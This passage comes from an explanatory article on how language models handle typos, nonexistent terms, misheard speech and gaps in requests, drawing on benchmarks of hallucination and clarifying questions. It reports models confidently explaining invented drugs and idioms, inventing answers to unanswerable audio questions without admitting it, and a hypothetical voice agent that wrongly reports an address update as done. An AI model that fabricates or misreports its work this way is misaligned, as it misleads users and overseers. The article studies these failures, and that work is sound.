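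Zhu and colleagues also built a more careful corrector that looked for rare, surprising or fragmented words and replaced them with similar dictionary words. It was fairly good at finding typos, but it restored the right word only 67% to 70% of the time, had a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%, and did not reliably improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fragment at least signals that something is wrong, whereas "a fluent substitution silently alters the semantics".

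### Same symptoms, different advice

A wrong answer to a maths problem is easy to detect, but a typo may change a model's medical advice without the patient noticing. If a patient writes "I've been feelign more tired than usual", the model will probably reply about tiredness, and the patient will reasonably conclude that it understood.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this with 61 cancer patients' cases, written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed the messages in nine ways that kept the medical facts the same, such as adding typos, extra spaces, capital letters or more dramatic language. Four models, including GPT-4 and a medical model, answered the messages. One of the four, Llama-3-8B, also recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have something like a lab test.

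Models vary their answers even when the message stays the same, so Gourabathina and colleagues compared the effect of each change to a message with the effect of sending the original again. Adding typos changed the advice about managing at home about 7 percentage points more often than repeating the clean message did. It changed advice about seeing a clinician about 3 points more often, and advice about tests 1 point more often.

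The evidence that typos lead to *less* care is weaker. Typos increased switches towards managing at home by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, and switches away from a clinic visit by 1.9 points, which was only just significant. Dramatic language had a larger effect, changing the advice about managing at home 13 points more often, with 6.5 points of that towards less care. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home for all nine changes to the text, but that range matches how often the advice changed in either direction.

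In simulated consultations based on medical exam cases, typos reduced the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by about 7 points. MIT News reports that the same kinds of changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy in follow-up work.

These were older models, and the smallest of them, Llama-3-8B, classified the answers. The experiment also can't show why the advice changed. A model might treat typos as a clue about the writer, perhaps that they are young, hurried or not fluent in English, or the fragments might disturb its judgment. In either case, charitable reconstruction requires the model both to recover the intended words and to give the advice it would have given without the typos. A developer can test for this by sending the same message with and without typos, many times each, and comparing the advice.

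### Words that don't exist

"Feelign" is a misspelling of a real word, but some unfamiliar words have no correct version for a model to find. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 terms and names that sound real but apparently aren't, to test whether models would flag them as unfamiliar.

Jung and Gonen's program makes terms by cutting up real words and joining the pieces. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", which then replaces a word in a real term to give "entermolecule chemistry". Names combine a common pattern with a specific phrase, as in the invented conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". Some of the results, such as "Airsicol" and "Clutterine", could pass for drug names. Jung and Gonen then searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded any result that appeared even once.

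They asked models about each term in several ways, and counted a response as a hallucination if the model gave information about the term without enough doubt or warning. The wording of the question made a large difference. These are the hallucination rates for a selection of the 23 models on 1,060 false medical, scientific and legal terms:

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
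|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always expressed doubt when asked whether the terms were real, but it explained about four in ten of them when asked what they meant. Users who have a wrong word in mind rarely ask whether it exists. They ask what it means or how much to take, the kind of question models handle worst. A developer could have the model check whether an unfamiliar word exists before answering.

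The newer Gemini model did no better than the older one, and the larger models weren't reliably better than the smaller ones. Medical training helped in one comparison and hurt in another.

Some of these rates are probably too high, because not every false term is meaningless. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list, but levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor might sensibly take the phrase to mean a skin reaction to it. Explaining that phrase is a much smaller mistake than describing the side effects of Clutterine.

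Refusing to explain anything unfamiliar isn't a solution, because the models that were best at admitting they didn't know false terms also tended to decline more questions about real, common ones. Jung and Gonen also found that models treat rare real terms much as they treat false ones, so a person with a rare disease may get either an invented explanation or a denial that the disease exists.

### False details in medical cases

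A false term is harder to notice when it is one detail among many. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. One chatbot described the fictitious Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

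The six models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Adding a warning of about a sentence to the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of experiments like this one, classes these prompts as unlike real use because they deliberately misrepresent the facts. This does limit what the percentages mean, since few doctors would knowingly give a chatbot an invented disease. But false terms can also get into medical notes by accident, as when a speech recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for a real antifungal. A model that reads the note later can't distinguish such an accident from a deliberate falsehood.

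Omar and colleagues later ran a much larger test, with 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie* that models can treat confident medical language as true by default. This is a problem for garbled requests because a wrong word in an otherwise professional sentence sounds as confident as the rest.

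### The badger

In April 2025, people found that if they typed a made-up saying into Google followed by the word "meaning", the AI summary above the search results would confidently explain it. Android Authority, in *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw* (2025), and other outlets reported the best-known case, "You can't lick a badger twice". Google's summary explained it as meaning that you can't trick the same person twice.

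This is a rather good guess. "Lick" can mean defeat, and a badger that has lost once might well be more careful. Someone who heard a stranger use the phrase would probably interpret it in much the same way, just as Davidson's listeners understood Mrs Malaprop. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* identifies the mistake as assuming that the phrase was an established saying. A good answer would have been "I can't find this saying, but it could mean that you can't fool someone twice."

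SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for the meaning of "milk the thunder". The resulting summary cited a web page that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but didn't contain "milk the thunder". A citation can make a made-up meaning look better supported than it is, so a system that looks up an unknown phrase needs to check that the exact phrase is on the page.

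### One unknown drug name

A user might write, "The itching is keeping me awake. Can I take a second hydralyzine?" There appears to be no drug of that name. The word could be a misspelling of a known drug, the name of a new drug, a local name for something familiar, or a word with no meaning.

Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that doctors prescribe for itching, among other things. The misspelling "hydralyzine" is one letter away from hydralazine and two away from hydroxyzine, so a corrector that picks the nearest word will choose the blood pressure drug. But if the user mentions itching, they probably meant the antihistamine.

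The noisy-channel formula can combine these clues. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who mean hydralazine type "hydralyzine" five times as often as people who mean hydroxyzine. Suppose also that someone who asks about itching at night is 50 times as likely to be asking about hydroxyzine. If the person means one of the two, the probability that it is hydroxyzine is:

$$\frac{50 \times 1}{50 \times 1 + 1 \times 5} \approx 91\%$$

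If the message doesn't mention itching, and people ask about the two drugs equally often, the probability falls to 1/6, or about 17%, so one sentence of context changes which drug is more likely.

Even 91% isn't reassuring. The person might take hydralazine for blood pressure and have mentioned the itching because they suspect the tablets cause it. A second tablet could then lower their blood pressure too far. The figure of five to one is also doubtful. "Y" and "a" are far apart on an English keyboard, so this probably isn't a slip of the finger. The person may have half-remembered the name or blended the two, in which case counting letters is weak evidence of which drug they have.

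The similarity of the names also makes a silent substitution hard to catch, so users are least likely to check the names that a corrector is most likely to confuse. Someone who thinks their tablets are called "hydralyzine" is unlikely to notice if the model replies about "hydralazine", but would notice at once if it replied about "aspirin".

Nor can the model assume that the word is a mistake. These are the main clues for each possibility:

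| What the word could be | Evidence in favour |
|---|---|
| A misspelling | The label has a different, known name that fits the symptoms |
| A new drug | The label has this spelling, and a current register of medicines lists it as a recent approval |
| A local name | The label has this spelling, the person bought it abroad, and the listed ingredient is a familiar drug |
| Nothing at all | There is no label, registers don't list the name, and the person saw it only in a post or a chatbot's reply |

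A model can't tell from memory whether an unfamiliar drug name is invented or belongs to a drug released after the model's training ended. PhantomBench has the same limitation because Jung and Gonen searched documents that go no later than 2023, so their test would have counted a drug named in 2024 as nonexistent. However, a later web search flagged only 4.6% of a sample of their terms as real.

Looking the word up helps, and Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search were often better at recognising false terms. But finding no results is weaker evidence that a word is invented if it could be a local name, which may appear only on packaging or in another language. A familiar drug can also have different names in different countries, as with paracetamol and acetaminophen.

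The most useful question is what is printed on the label, letter by letter, including the active ingredient. If the printed name is "hydroxyzine", that is the drug. If it is "hydralyzine", the word isn't a misspelling, and the ingredient should show whether it is a local name for a known drug. If there is no label, the person may be about to take tablets that nobody can identify, which matters more than the spelling. Asking the person to retype the name would help less, because it would catch a typo, but someone who misremembers the name will misspell it the same way again.

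### Odd spellings that are right

A model often doesn't need to investigate an unfamiliar word, because the user has made its meaning clear. If someone writes, "We call the cupboard under the stairs the glumbo. Will a vacuum cleaner fit in a glumbo 60 cm wide?", the model should use the word and answer the question, without pointing out that "glumbo" isn't in the dictionary.

In exploratory experiments, *Dancing with Deer* (Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) found that both people and language models could work out how to use a new expression after seeing it once in context, but only people could reason about two such expressions in combination. A model may therefore understand "glumbo" but misunderstand a message that combines several family words, even if the user has explained each one.

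Some misspellings in computer code have to stay. Web browsers use a header called `Referer` to tell a site which page a visitor came from. The correct English spelling is "referrer", but the misspelling became part of the standard, and a model that corrects it may break the program. Programmers also misspell names they make up themselves. If a program calls a function `recieve_data` in all forty places it appears, that is the function's name, but if thirty-nine of them use `receive_data`, the one misspelling is probably a bug.

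The same test works outside code. A typing slip usually happens once, so an odd spelling that recurs throughout a message is either intentional or what the user believes is correct. Other clues that a spelling is intentional are a capital letter (as in the brand name Krispy Kreme), quotation marks, a definition, or a request to copy the word exactly. Fragmented tokens can prompt the model to look more closely at a word, but they don't by themselves show that it is wrong, because the invented "glumbo" will probably break into pieces just as the misspelt "porblem" does.

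Consistent spelling shows that the user chose the spelling deliberately, which is enough for a function name or a family word because the user decides what those are. But the person with the itching might write "hydralyzine" five times and be wrong every time, because the spelling doesn't change which drug is in the tablet.

### What to tell the user

If a user types "flights form Oslo", the model can list flights from Oslo without mentioning the typo, because the user will see where the flights leave from.

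When a different word would lead to a different answer, the reply should include both the word the user wrote and the word the model took it to mean. "Assuming that by 'hydralyzine' you mean hydroxyzine" lets the user check the name against the box, while "Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine" gives no hint that the model changed the word. The assumption should also come before the advice that depends on it, since people may stop reading once they have their answer.

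Even a stated assumption about which drug the user means does not justify advice on a second dose. A better reply would be: "I don't recognise 'hydralyzine'. It could be hydroxyzine, which is used for itching, or hydralazine, which is for blood pressure. What name and ingredient are on the label? Please don't take another until you've checked." This gives the reason for the question, and waiting is sensible whichever drug it is.

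"I don't recognise" is also more accurate than "there is no such drug", because models treat rare terms and false ones similarly. If the model has searched for the name, it can say where it looked.

A model that says it doesn't know a word should keep the rest of its reply short, because it can easily make mistakes when adding background about similar words. Jung and Gonen examined 64 responses in which models had declined to explain a false term, and 11 of them contained false information about something else. For example, when asked about a fictitious "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that the event wasn't widely known and then described an equally fictitious collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

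A spoken reply needs more care, because "hydroxyzine" and "hydralazine" sound alike and the listener can't see the spelling. The model can ask "Is it the one for itching or the one for blood pressure?", which is easier to answer than a choice between the two names.

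## Do models notice when too much is missing, and do they ask well?

To reply well to a user who asks about "hydralyzine", a model has to notice that it lacks information it needs and ask a question that will get it. A model can do either without the other. It may recognise that a word is missing but reply only "I can't answer that", which leaves the user to work out what went wrong. Or it may ask a question about every request without noticing whether anything is missing.

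### Hiding the answer under noise

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, built a benchmark that scores whether models notice when too much is missing and how well they ask about it. Each item is a recording and a question about it. In one recording, two people discuss food and the second says, "I like steak the most." The question is what the second speaker likes best. Huang and colleagues made two damaged copies of each recording. In one, noise covers a minor word such as "the", so a listener can still answer the question. In the other, noise covers the answer, "steak" in this example, so a listener can't answer it.

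Accuracy, $C$, is the share of questions that a model gets right on the original recordings and on those missing only a minor word. The asking score, $R$, comes from the recordings that lack the answer. A reply that identifies the gap and asks the user to fill it gets one point, a plain "I don't know" gets half a point, and anything else, such as an invented answer, gets nothing. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

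$$\text{Overall score} = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

The harmonic mean of two numbers is never more than twice the lower one. On short conversations, Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, had an accuracy of 77.3% and an asking score of 1.0%. The ordinary average, about 39%, would make the model look mediocre but usable, while the harmonic mean is 2.0%. A model that always answers gets zero however accurate it is, and so does a model that always asks.

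These are the results for six of the seven models, on 1,000 questions about short conversations and 1,000 about longer recordings:

| Model | Short: accuracy | Short: asking | Short: overall | Long: accuracy | Long: asking | Long: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0% | 77.2% | 65.7% | 11.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8% | 14.2% | 23.7% | 39.5% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
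| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2% | 6.2% | 11.5% | 40.6% | 11.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 53.5% | 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5% | 37.7% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 10.1% | 15.0% |

Gemini 2.5 was the most accurate model on both sets, but its asking score fell sharply on the longer recordings. Huang and colleagues suggest that a missing word is harder to notice in long, acoustically difficult speech. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o's asking score went up.

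Models that ask at different rates can get the same asking score. Gemini's 63.0% could mean that it asked for the missing word 63% of the time and made something up otherwise, or that it asked 26% of the time and said "I don't know" the rest of the time. The 11.2% is easier to interpret, because a model can only score that low if at least 77% of its replies neither asked nor admitted a problem.

In the published example of good behaviour, four models report that the recording doesn't mention the second speaker's favourite food, or that they can't determine it. None asks a question. In the bad example, noise hides the name of a speaker's favourite city, Boston, and every model names a different city.

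The benchmark is a little unfair as a test of whether models ask for clarification, though that doesn't excuse inventing a city. The prompt told models only to answer the question based on the audio, and a user who plays a recording of two strangers can't get either of them to repeat a word. "There's noise over the name of the food" might be the most helpful reply, but it wouldn't earn full marks. Models may therefore ask more readily when the gap is in the user's own request.

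Huang and colleagues also tried to make the gap easier to notice. Telling models to transcribe the recording before answering had little consistent effect. Covering a longer stretch of sound around the answer raised most models' overall scores considerably. This suggests that models may handle short gaps worse, which is a problem for garbled requests because losing one short word can matter as much as losing half a sentence.

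### Are newer models better?

All the models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on conversations among several people. In 96 of its English scenes, a background voice states the fact the assistant needs while others are talking. The researchers varied that voice's volume from louder than the main conversation to much fainter, and counted how often a model that missed the fact admitted missing it.

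GPT Realtime 2.1, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, admitted between 42% and 56% of its misses at every volume. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted 44.4% of its misses when the voice was loudest and 6.2% when it was faintest. It also missed far more when the voice was faint, so the share of scenes in which it missed the fact and did not admit it rose from about 21% to 79%.

People who did the same task caught 98.5% of the facts at the loudest level and 15.5% at the faintest, almost the same as Gemini's 15.6%. The faintest speech was close to inaudible for everyone, yet models became more likely to report a fact from the louder conversation instead of saying they couldn't hear. The result probably differs from the one with wider bursts of noise because a long burst leaves an obvious gap, while a clear voice over a faint one gives models plenty of other material to answer from.

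*MISHAP-Bench* (2026) gives little sign that later models have solved the problem. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni, the model with the asking score of 1.0%, had the two lowest hallucination rates on the benchmark's questions about speech, music and other sounds. Gemini 3.7 Flash still hallucinated in more than 30% of its responses.

### Consistently wrong

A model can invent an answer every time it is asked the same question, so checking whether its answers differ may not reveal that it is guessing. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) tested this check in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, using Qwen2-Audio, an older open model, and 235 questions that the recordings didn't answer. Ten attempts produced the same verdict on 92% of the questions, usually because the model made up an answer every time. Disagreement between attempts was no better than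 chance at predicting which questions the model would wrongly answer.

A small program that read the model's internal state before the model began its reply did better. When the program was given two unanswerable questions, one that the model would answer anyway and one that it would decline, it could tell which was which about 77% of the time. The model's internal state therefore contains some trace of the problem that its answers don't show. The estimate is rough because the model declined only 25 of the questions.

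Even when allowed to say "I don't know", Qwen2-Audio still answered 69.8% of the unanswerable questions, down from 94.0% without that permission. A cascade of similar size answered 67.7%, but it also declined 11.3% of the questions it could have answered, compared with 0.7% for Qwen2-Audio.

Nesterenko and colleagues also found that testing a cascade only on synthetic speech can hide how often it invents answers. They asked it the same questions about two spoken versions of each passage. It invented answers to 11.1% of the unanswerable questions when a synthetic voice read the passages, and to 65.9% when people read them. Qwen2-Audio's rate did not change significantly.

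### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

A model shouldn't always ask about a gap it notices, because context may fill the gap reliably. If someone has you build a green stack of three blocks and then says "now build a yellow stack", you will probably use three blocks again. Linguists call such an inference cancelable, because the speaker could add "but make it two" without contradicting themselves. How far to trust these inferences depends on the speaker.

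*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn whose missing details they can reliably guess. A model places coloured blocks on a grid, following written instructions from two characters. Each character gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out either the colour or the number of blocks. The obvious guess is right for all 12 of Pragmatic Pia's incomplete instructions but only 4 of Literal Lisa's. The model sees the intended structure after each attempt, so it has a chance to learn the difference between them.

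In one version of the task, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.28 lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's were 0.1 lower. On complete instructions, all three models' ratings stayed high for both characters. GPT-5.1 and Gemini had evidently learned that Lisa's words were reliable but guesses about what she left out were not.

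In the other version, models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. With Pia, twelve obvious guesses earn 120 points, while asking every time earns 60. With Lisa, twelve obvious guesses lose 40 points, while asking every time still earns 60. A sensible builder would therefore soon stop asking Pia and keep asking Lisa. None of the models did this:

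| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1's ratings showed the most doubt about Lisa, yet it never asked her anything. Gemini asked about almost every incomplete instruction, including those from Pia, whose omissions had never caused trouble. These results show that a model's ability to report doubt is poor evidence that it will act on that doubt. Because the ratings and the questions come from separate sessions, they don't show whether a model doubted a particular instruction and guessed anyway.

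Half of the people who did the confidence task typed at least one question unprompted, although asking earned no points and nobody answered. Those people asked on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, a modest difference but a clearer one than Claude's.

In a pilot with no penalty for asking questions, the models asked about nearly every incomplete instruction. The penalty affected their behaviour much more than who was speaking did. After the confidence task, all three models commented that Pia's instructions were easier to follow. They had noticed a difference, but mistakenly thought that Lisa left out information more often, when both left out the same amount. An assistant that made this mistake with a real user might ask for more detail every time, when it only needed to stop making assumptions.

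### Couldn't hear, or couldn't understand?

The best question depends on why the system missed a word. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes words that a speech recogniser couldn't hear, because of noise or a bad connection, from words that it heard clearly but couldn't make sense of, such as a rare name or a word in an unfamiliar accent. Repeating a word somewhere quieter helps with noise, but the recogniser will probably get a rare name wrong again, so the system should ask for the spelling or the meaning.

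Peng and colleagues attached four small detectors to an existing speech recogniser. The detectors use the recogniser's internal signals to flag unheard words, unfamiliar words, places where words have dropped out, and the kind of interference present. GPT-5.2 reads the transcript with these flags and asks up to three rounds of questions. If a word seems both noisy and unfamiliar, the system treats it as unfamiliar, because having the user repeat it wouldn't be enough.

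On clear recordings of financial calls, the detector for unfamiliar words found 58% of the wrong words, compared with 24% for a confidence score adjusted to raise about as many false alarms. The system found 63% of dropped words when part of the recording had gone silent, but only about 22% in background noise. This is progress, because ordinary confidence scores can't flag dropped words at all, but the system would still usually miss a "not" lost in background noise.

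Three rounds of questions cut the word error rate on noisy financial calls from 17.6% to 12.1%. For speakers with Indian accents, the rate fell from 6.1% to 4.7%. On clearly read news, silent correction by GPT-5.2 worked about as well as asking. With noise or accents, asking worked much better because the answers gave new evidence about what the person had said.

Noticing an error mattered more than identifying its cause. Of 1,093 errors caused by noise, the system correctly attributed 69% to noise. For another 25%, it judged the audio to be clean and simply asked the user to repeat, which is still reasonable. Across the test, requests with a wrong diagnosis kept roughly 60% of the improvement that a correct one brought. The bigger loss came from requests with errors that the system didn't flag.

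GPT-5.2 stood in for real users in these tests, and a synthetic voice with no strong accent read out its replies. When Peng and colleagues had the voice imitate the original speakers' Indian accents, the reduction in errors fell from 22% to 15%. The smaller reduction is still useful, but people whose accents cause errors will also answer in those accents.

### Interrupting about a few words

Peng and colleagues' system waits until the user has finished. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, describe one that interrupts while the person is still talking and asks about a few words only. It is called PARDON and is separate from the *Pardon?* benchmark. It works in five steps:

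1. **Learning what a repetition would fix.** For training, PARDON uses speech that a distant microphone and a close one recorded at the same time. The same recogniser transcribes both. Where the close recording gives a different result, a clearer repetition would probably help. Where both contain the same mistake, as often happens with words that sound identical, PARDON learns not to ask.
2. **Scoring each word.** As the person talks, PARDON estimates how many errors a repetition would fix at each word and in the gap just before it.
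3. **Grouping the words.** It looks for a run of words where the expected benefit outweighs the trouble of interrupting.
4. **Asking.** It quotes up to two words on either side of the run and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. In one meeting, for example, it asked what the speaker had said between "like um" and "or".
5. **Changing only that part.** The recogniser transcribes the reply, and a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, writes a replacement for the words in question. Every other word stays as it was.

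The score in the second step is

$$m = e\,[(1-d) + d\,\ell]$$

Here $e$ is the probability that a repetition would fix an error at this point, $d$ is the probability that such an error consists of dropped words, and $\ell$ is the expected number of dropped words. With invented figures of 0.6 for $e$, 0.5 for $d$ and 3 for $\ell$, $m$ is 0.6 × (0.5 + 1.5), or 1.2 errors.

To group words, PARDON subtracts a fixed penalty from each word's score, because the speaker has to repeat the word. With a penalty of 0.5 per word, three words that score 1.2, 0.8 and 0.9 have a net benefit of 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.4, or 1.4. This justifies an interruption if the penalty for interrupting is 1. PARDON then waits until the running total has fallen by the interruption penalty, which takes two clear words here, so that it doesn't ask for a repetition while the noise continues.

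In one meeting about designing a remote control, the recogniser transcribed a remark as "We have the number buttons, I guess." PARDON asked what came before "the number", and the reply was "Leave out". The first transcript meant nearly the opposite of what the speaker had said, but it was fluent, so a corrector that read only the text would have had no reason to change it.

PARDON reduced the word error rate by up to 24%. On office meetings recorded from a distance, where the recogniser got about 30% of words wrong, it reduced the error rate by 23% with synthetic replies and by 16% with replies taken from the speaker's own close microphone. Using the recogniser's list of candidates to correct the transcript without asking the speaker reduced errors by 6%. Software that cleaned up the noise before recognition slightly increased the error rate.

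Those reductions required roughly five interruptions per minute of speech. In the study of 12 languages, people asked about once every 1.4 minutes. The comparison is harsh because the recordings were unusually hard to hear, but five interruptions a minute would still be too many for a meeting. PARDON needed one to two per minute just to beat silent correction. However, a person giving an assistant a single instruction might well accept one question, and Parashar and colleagues let developers raise the penalty for interrupting.

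Some questions also failed to help, and the published examples show several ways this can happen:

- **The system misheard the reply.** One speaker's repetition came out as "For hell yeah, the whistle", and the original mistake stayed in the transcript.
- **The reply was right but the correction was wrong.** A speaker repeated a passage that mentioned subtitles and buttons. The language model kept only the last few words and left both out.
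- **There was nothing to fix.** PARDON asked about the word "menu", which was correct. The reply was "Menu", and the language model deleted the word anyway.

The simulated replies also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because they always contained the speaker's original words. Real people often rephrase, add an explanation or answer only part of the question. Because PARDON learns to ignore errors that a clearer recording wouldn't fix, it does little for someone whose accent causes recognition errors even at close range. That person needs to be able to spell a word or choose from a list.

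### What each question lets the user correct

Suppose a user says, "Cancel Tuesday's delivery and send it to my sister's." The assistant hears "Cancel Thursday's delivery and send it", followed by noise. It detects the missing ending but not the wrong day.

| The assistant's question | What the user can correct | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Please repeat that." | Anything, but without knowing what the assistant misheard | The assistant hears "Thursday" again |
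| "Did you mean send it tomorrow or send it back?" | The ending, but only by rejecting both guesses | The wrong day stays hidden |
| "I heard 'Cancel Thursday's delivery and send it', but not the part after that." | The ending and the day | The user doesn't notice "Thursday" |

"Please repeat that" is the right question when the assistant has caught almost nothing. The assistant doesn't have to assume anything, and hearing the whole request again can fix errors it never suspected. But the user has to repeat everything and can't tell which word to pronounce more carefully.

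A question that offers two readings is quick to answer and works well when the assistant has good reason to think one of them is right. The options should sound different, as in "a quarter of an hour, or nearly an hour?", because "fifteen or fifty?" could lead to the same mistake again. But the question can also steer the user. Someone in a hurry may accept the closer of two wrong guesses, and the question doesn't prompt them to check the rest of the request.

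Repeating what the assistant heard takes longer, but it is usually the best choice when most of the request got through. The user can supply the missing part and catch any mistake the assistant didn't notice. With a long request, the assistant can repeat just the details that would do the most harm if wrong, such as the day, the person or the amount.

PARDON's question is a shorter version of this. In the delivery example, it would ask, "What did you say after 'send it'?" This tells the user where the gap is, but not that the system heard "Thursday". If the user replied, "To my sister's, and I said Tuesday", PARDON could add the sister but couldn't change the day, because it edits only the words it asked about. That limit is a sensible way to avoid over-correcting a transcript. But an assistant that is about to cancel a delivery should accept a correction to any part of the request, especially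 one the user volunteers.

A clarifying question helps only if the model handles the answer well. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how five language models respond when a user challenges their answer. Some resisted almost all corrections, including right ones, and others accepted even misleading ones. Accepting corrections too easily is a particular problem in speech, because the model will also accept a correction that the recogniser has garbled. The assistant can let the user spot either fault by stating the revised request before it acts: "Cancelling Tuesday's delivery and sending it to your sister's."

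## What happens when a voice agent acts on misheard words?

A voice agent talks with a caller and uses software tools to look up and change records. If it mishears a surname, it may search for the wrong name, open the wrong account and change it. The same mistake in a dictation program would put one wrong word in the transcript.

### One wrong surname

Suppose Joan Hartley phones her electricity company to change her postal address, and the agent hears "Joan Hartnell". If no customer has that name, the agent's search finds nothing, and it has a reason to ask for the spelling. But if the company does have a customer called Joan Hartnell, the search succeeds, which can look like proof that the agent heard correctly.

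The agent then puts Hartley's new address on Hartnell's account and reports, "I've updated your address." Hartley hangs up satisfied. Hartnell's bills then go to Hartley's new home, while Hartley's own bills still go to her old one. A failed search would have been much better, because it would have exposed the mistake before the agent changed anything. If companies require a second detail, such as a postcode, to match the same account, a misheard name is more likely to end in a failed search.

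### Why a good guess doesn't help

Guessing what a user meant works when some readings are much likelier than others, as with the kitchen timer, where fifteen minutes was a far more common request than fifty. This is rarely true of exact values. If noise covers the last digit of an order number, all ten digits are about equally likely, and a guess will be right about one time in ten. A model can still fluently produce a complete order number, but that fluency is not evidence that the last digit is correct.

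Surnames are a little different because some are more common than others, but nothing in a request to change an address makes Hartley more likely than Hartnell.

An agent is more likely to get a longer code wrong. If it gets each character right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get a ten-character code entirely right only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). About a quarter of the codes would be useless, even though a reader could easily follow a paragraph with 3% of its letters wrong.

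Some codes include a check digit, which software calculates from the other characters, so a single wrong character usually makes the code invalid. The check reveals the error but not the correct character. The company's records can also narrow the possibilities. If Hartley has already given her account number, the agent only has to decide whether "Hartnell" could be a mishearing of the name on that account.

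### Collecting one value

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how well voice agents collect a single missing value, such as an email address, over the phone. The simulated callers were unusually helpful, spelling accurately when asked and correcting the agent if it read back something wrong. A text agent got all 200 tasks right. On the same tasks, OpenAI's voice model, on its highest reasoning setting, got 69% of values wrong on the first attempt, while Google's got 65% wrong and xAI's 42%.

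Each task took place three times: in an ordinary call, with heavy noise, and with interruptions. This table shows how often an agent ended up with exactly the right value all three times:

| Kind of value | Right in all three calls |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
| Street addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Invented names | 3% |
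| Medicines | 2% |

Dates have a fixed format and few possible values, which an agent can use to reconstruct a garbled date. Medicines also come from a limited list, but Ray and Barres didn't give the agents that list. Half the values of each kind were deliberately difficult, so the percentages are probably lower than they would be for a typical mix of callers.

The agents had some ability to detect possible mistakes. OpenAI's agent checked 66% of the values it got wrong and 50% of those it got right. But only 24% to 37% of the wrong values that agents checked ended up correct, depending on the agent. Ray and Barres found that agents often repeated their mistake or invented a replacement.

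Detailed instructions, similar to OpenAI's read-back rules, raised the rate of success across all three calls by 14 to 31 percentage points and made each call 21 to 28 seconds longer. Even with them, the best success rate was 54%.

Calls that involved several values were also more likely to fail. When agents had to collect three values, they got 75% of the individual values right, but got all three right in only 53% of calls. Checking each value before moving on, and trying again if it was wrong, raised success on calls with two or three values from 64% to 82%. A real company can check a surname it already has on file this way, but not a new email address.

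Two reviewers examined 90 failed calls and blamed the agent in 81. They attributed 42 of those to misheard words, 16 to reasoning, 6 to problems detecting when someone was speaking, and 2 to invented information. They couldn't agree on the cause of the other 15. So mishearing caused at least half of the agents' failures, which is unsurprising in calls that mostly involve collecting a value.

### Whole customer service calls

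*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested longer calls, in which agents also had to follow company policy and choose the right actions. The 278 tasks involved shop returns, flight changes and phone contracts. GPT-4.1 wrote the simulated caller's lines and a synthetic voice spoke them. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and no background noise. The realistic condition added other accents, noise, dropouts, interruptions, coughs and remarks to other people. To pass, an agent had to leave the company's database in the correct state and give the caller any required information.

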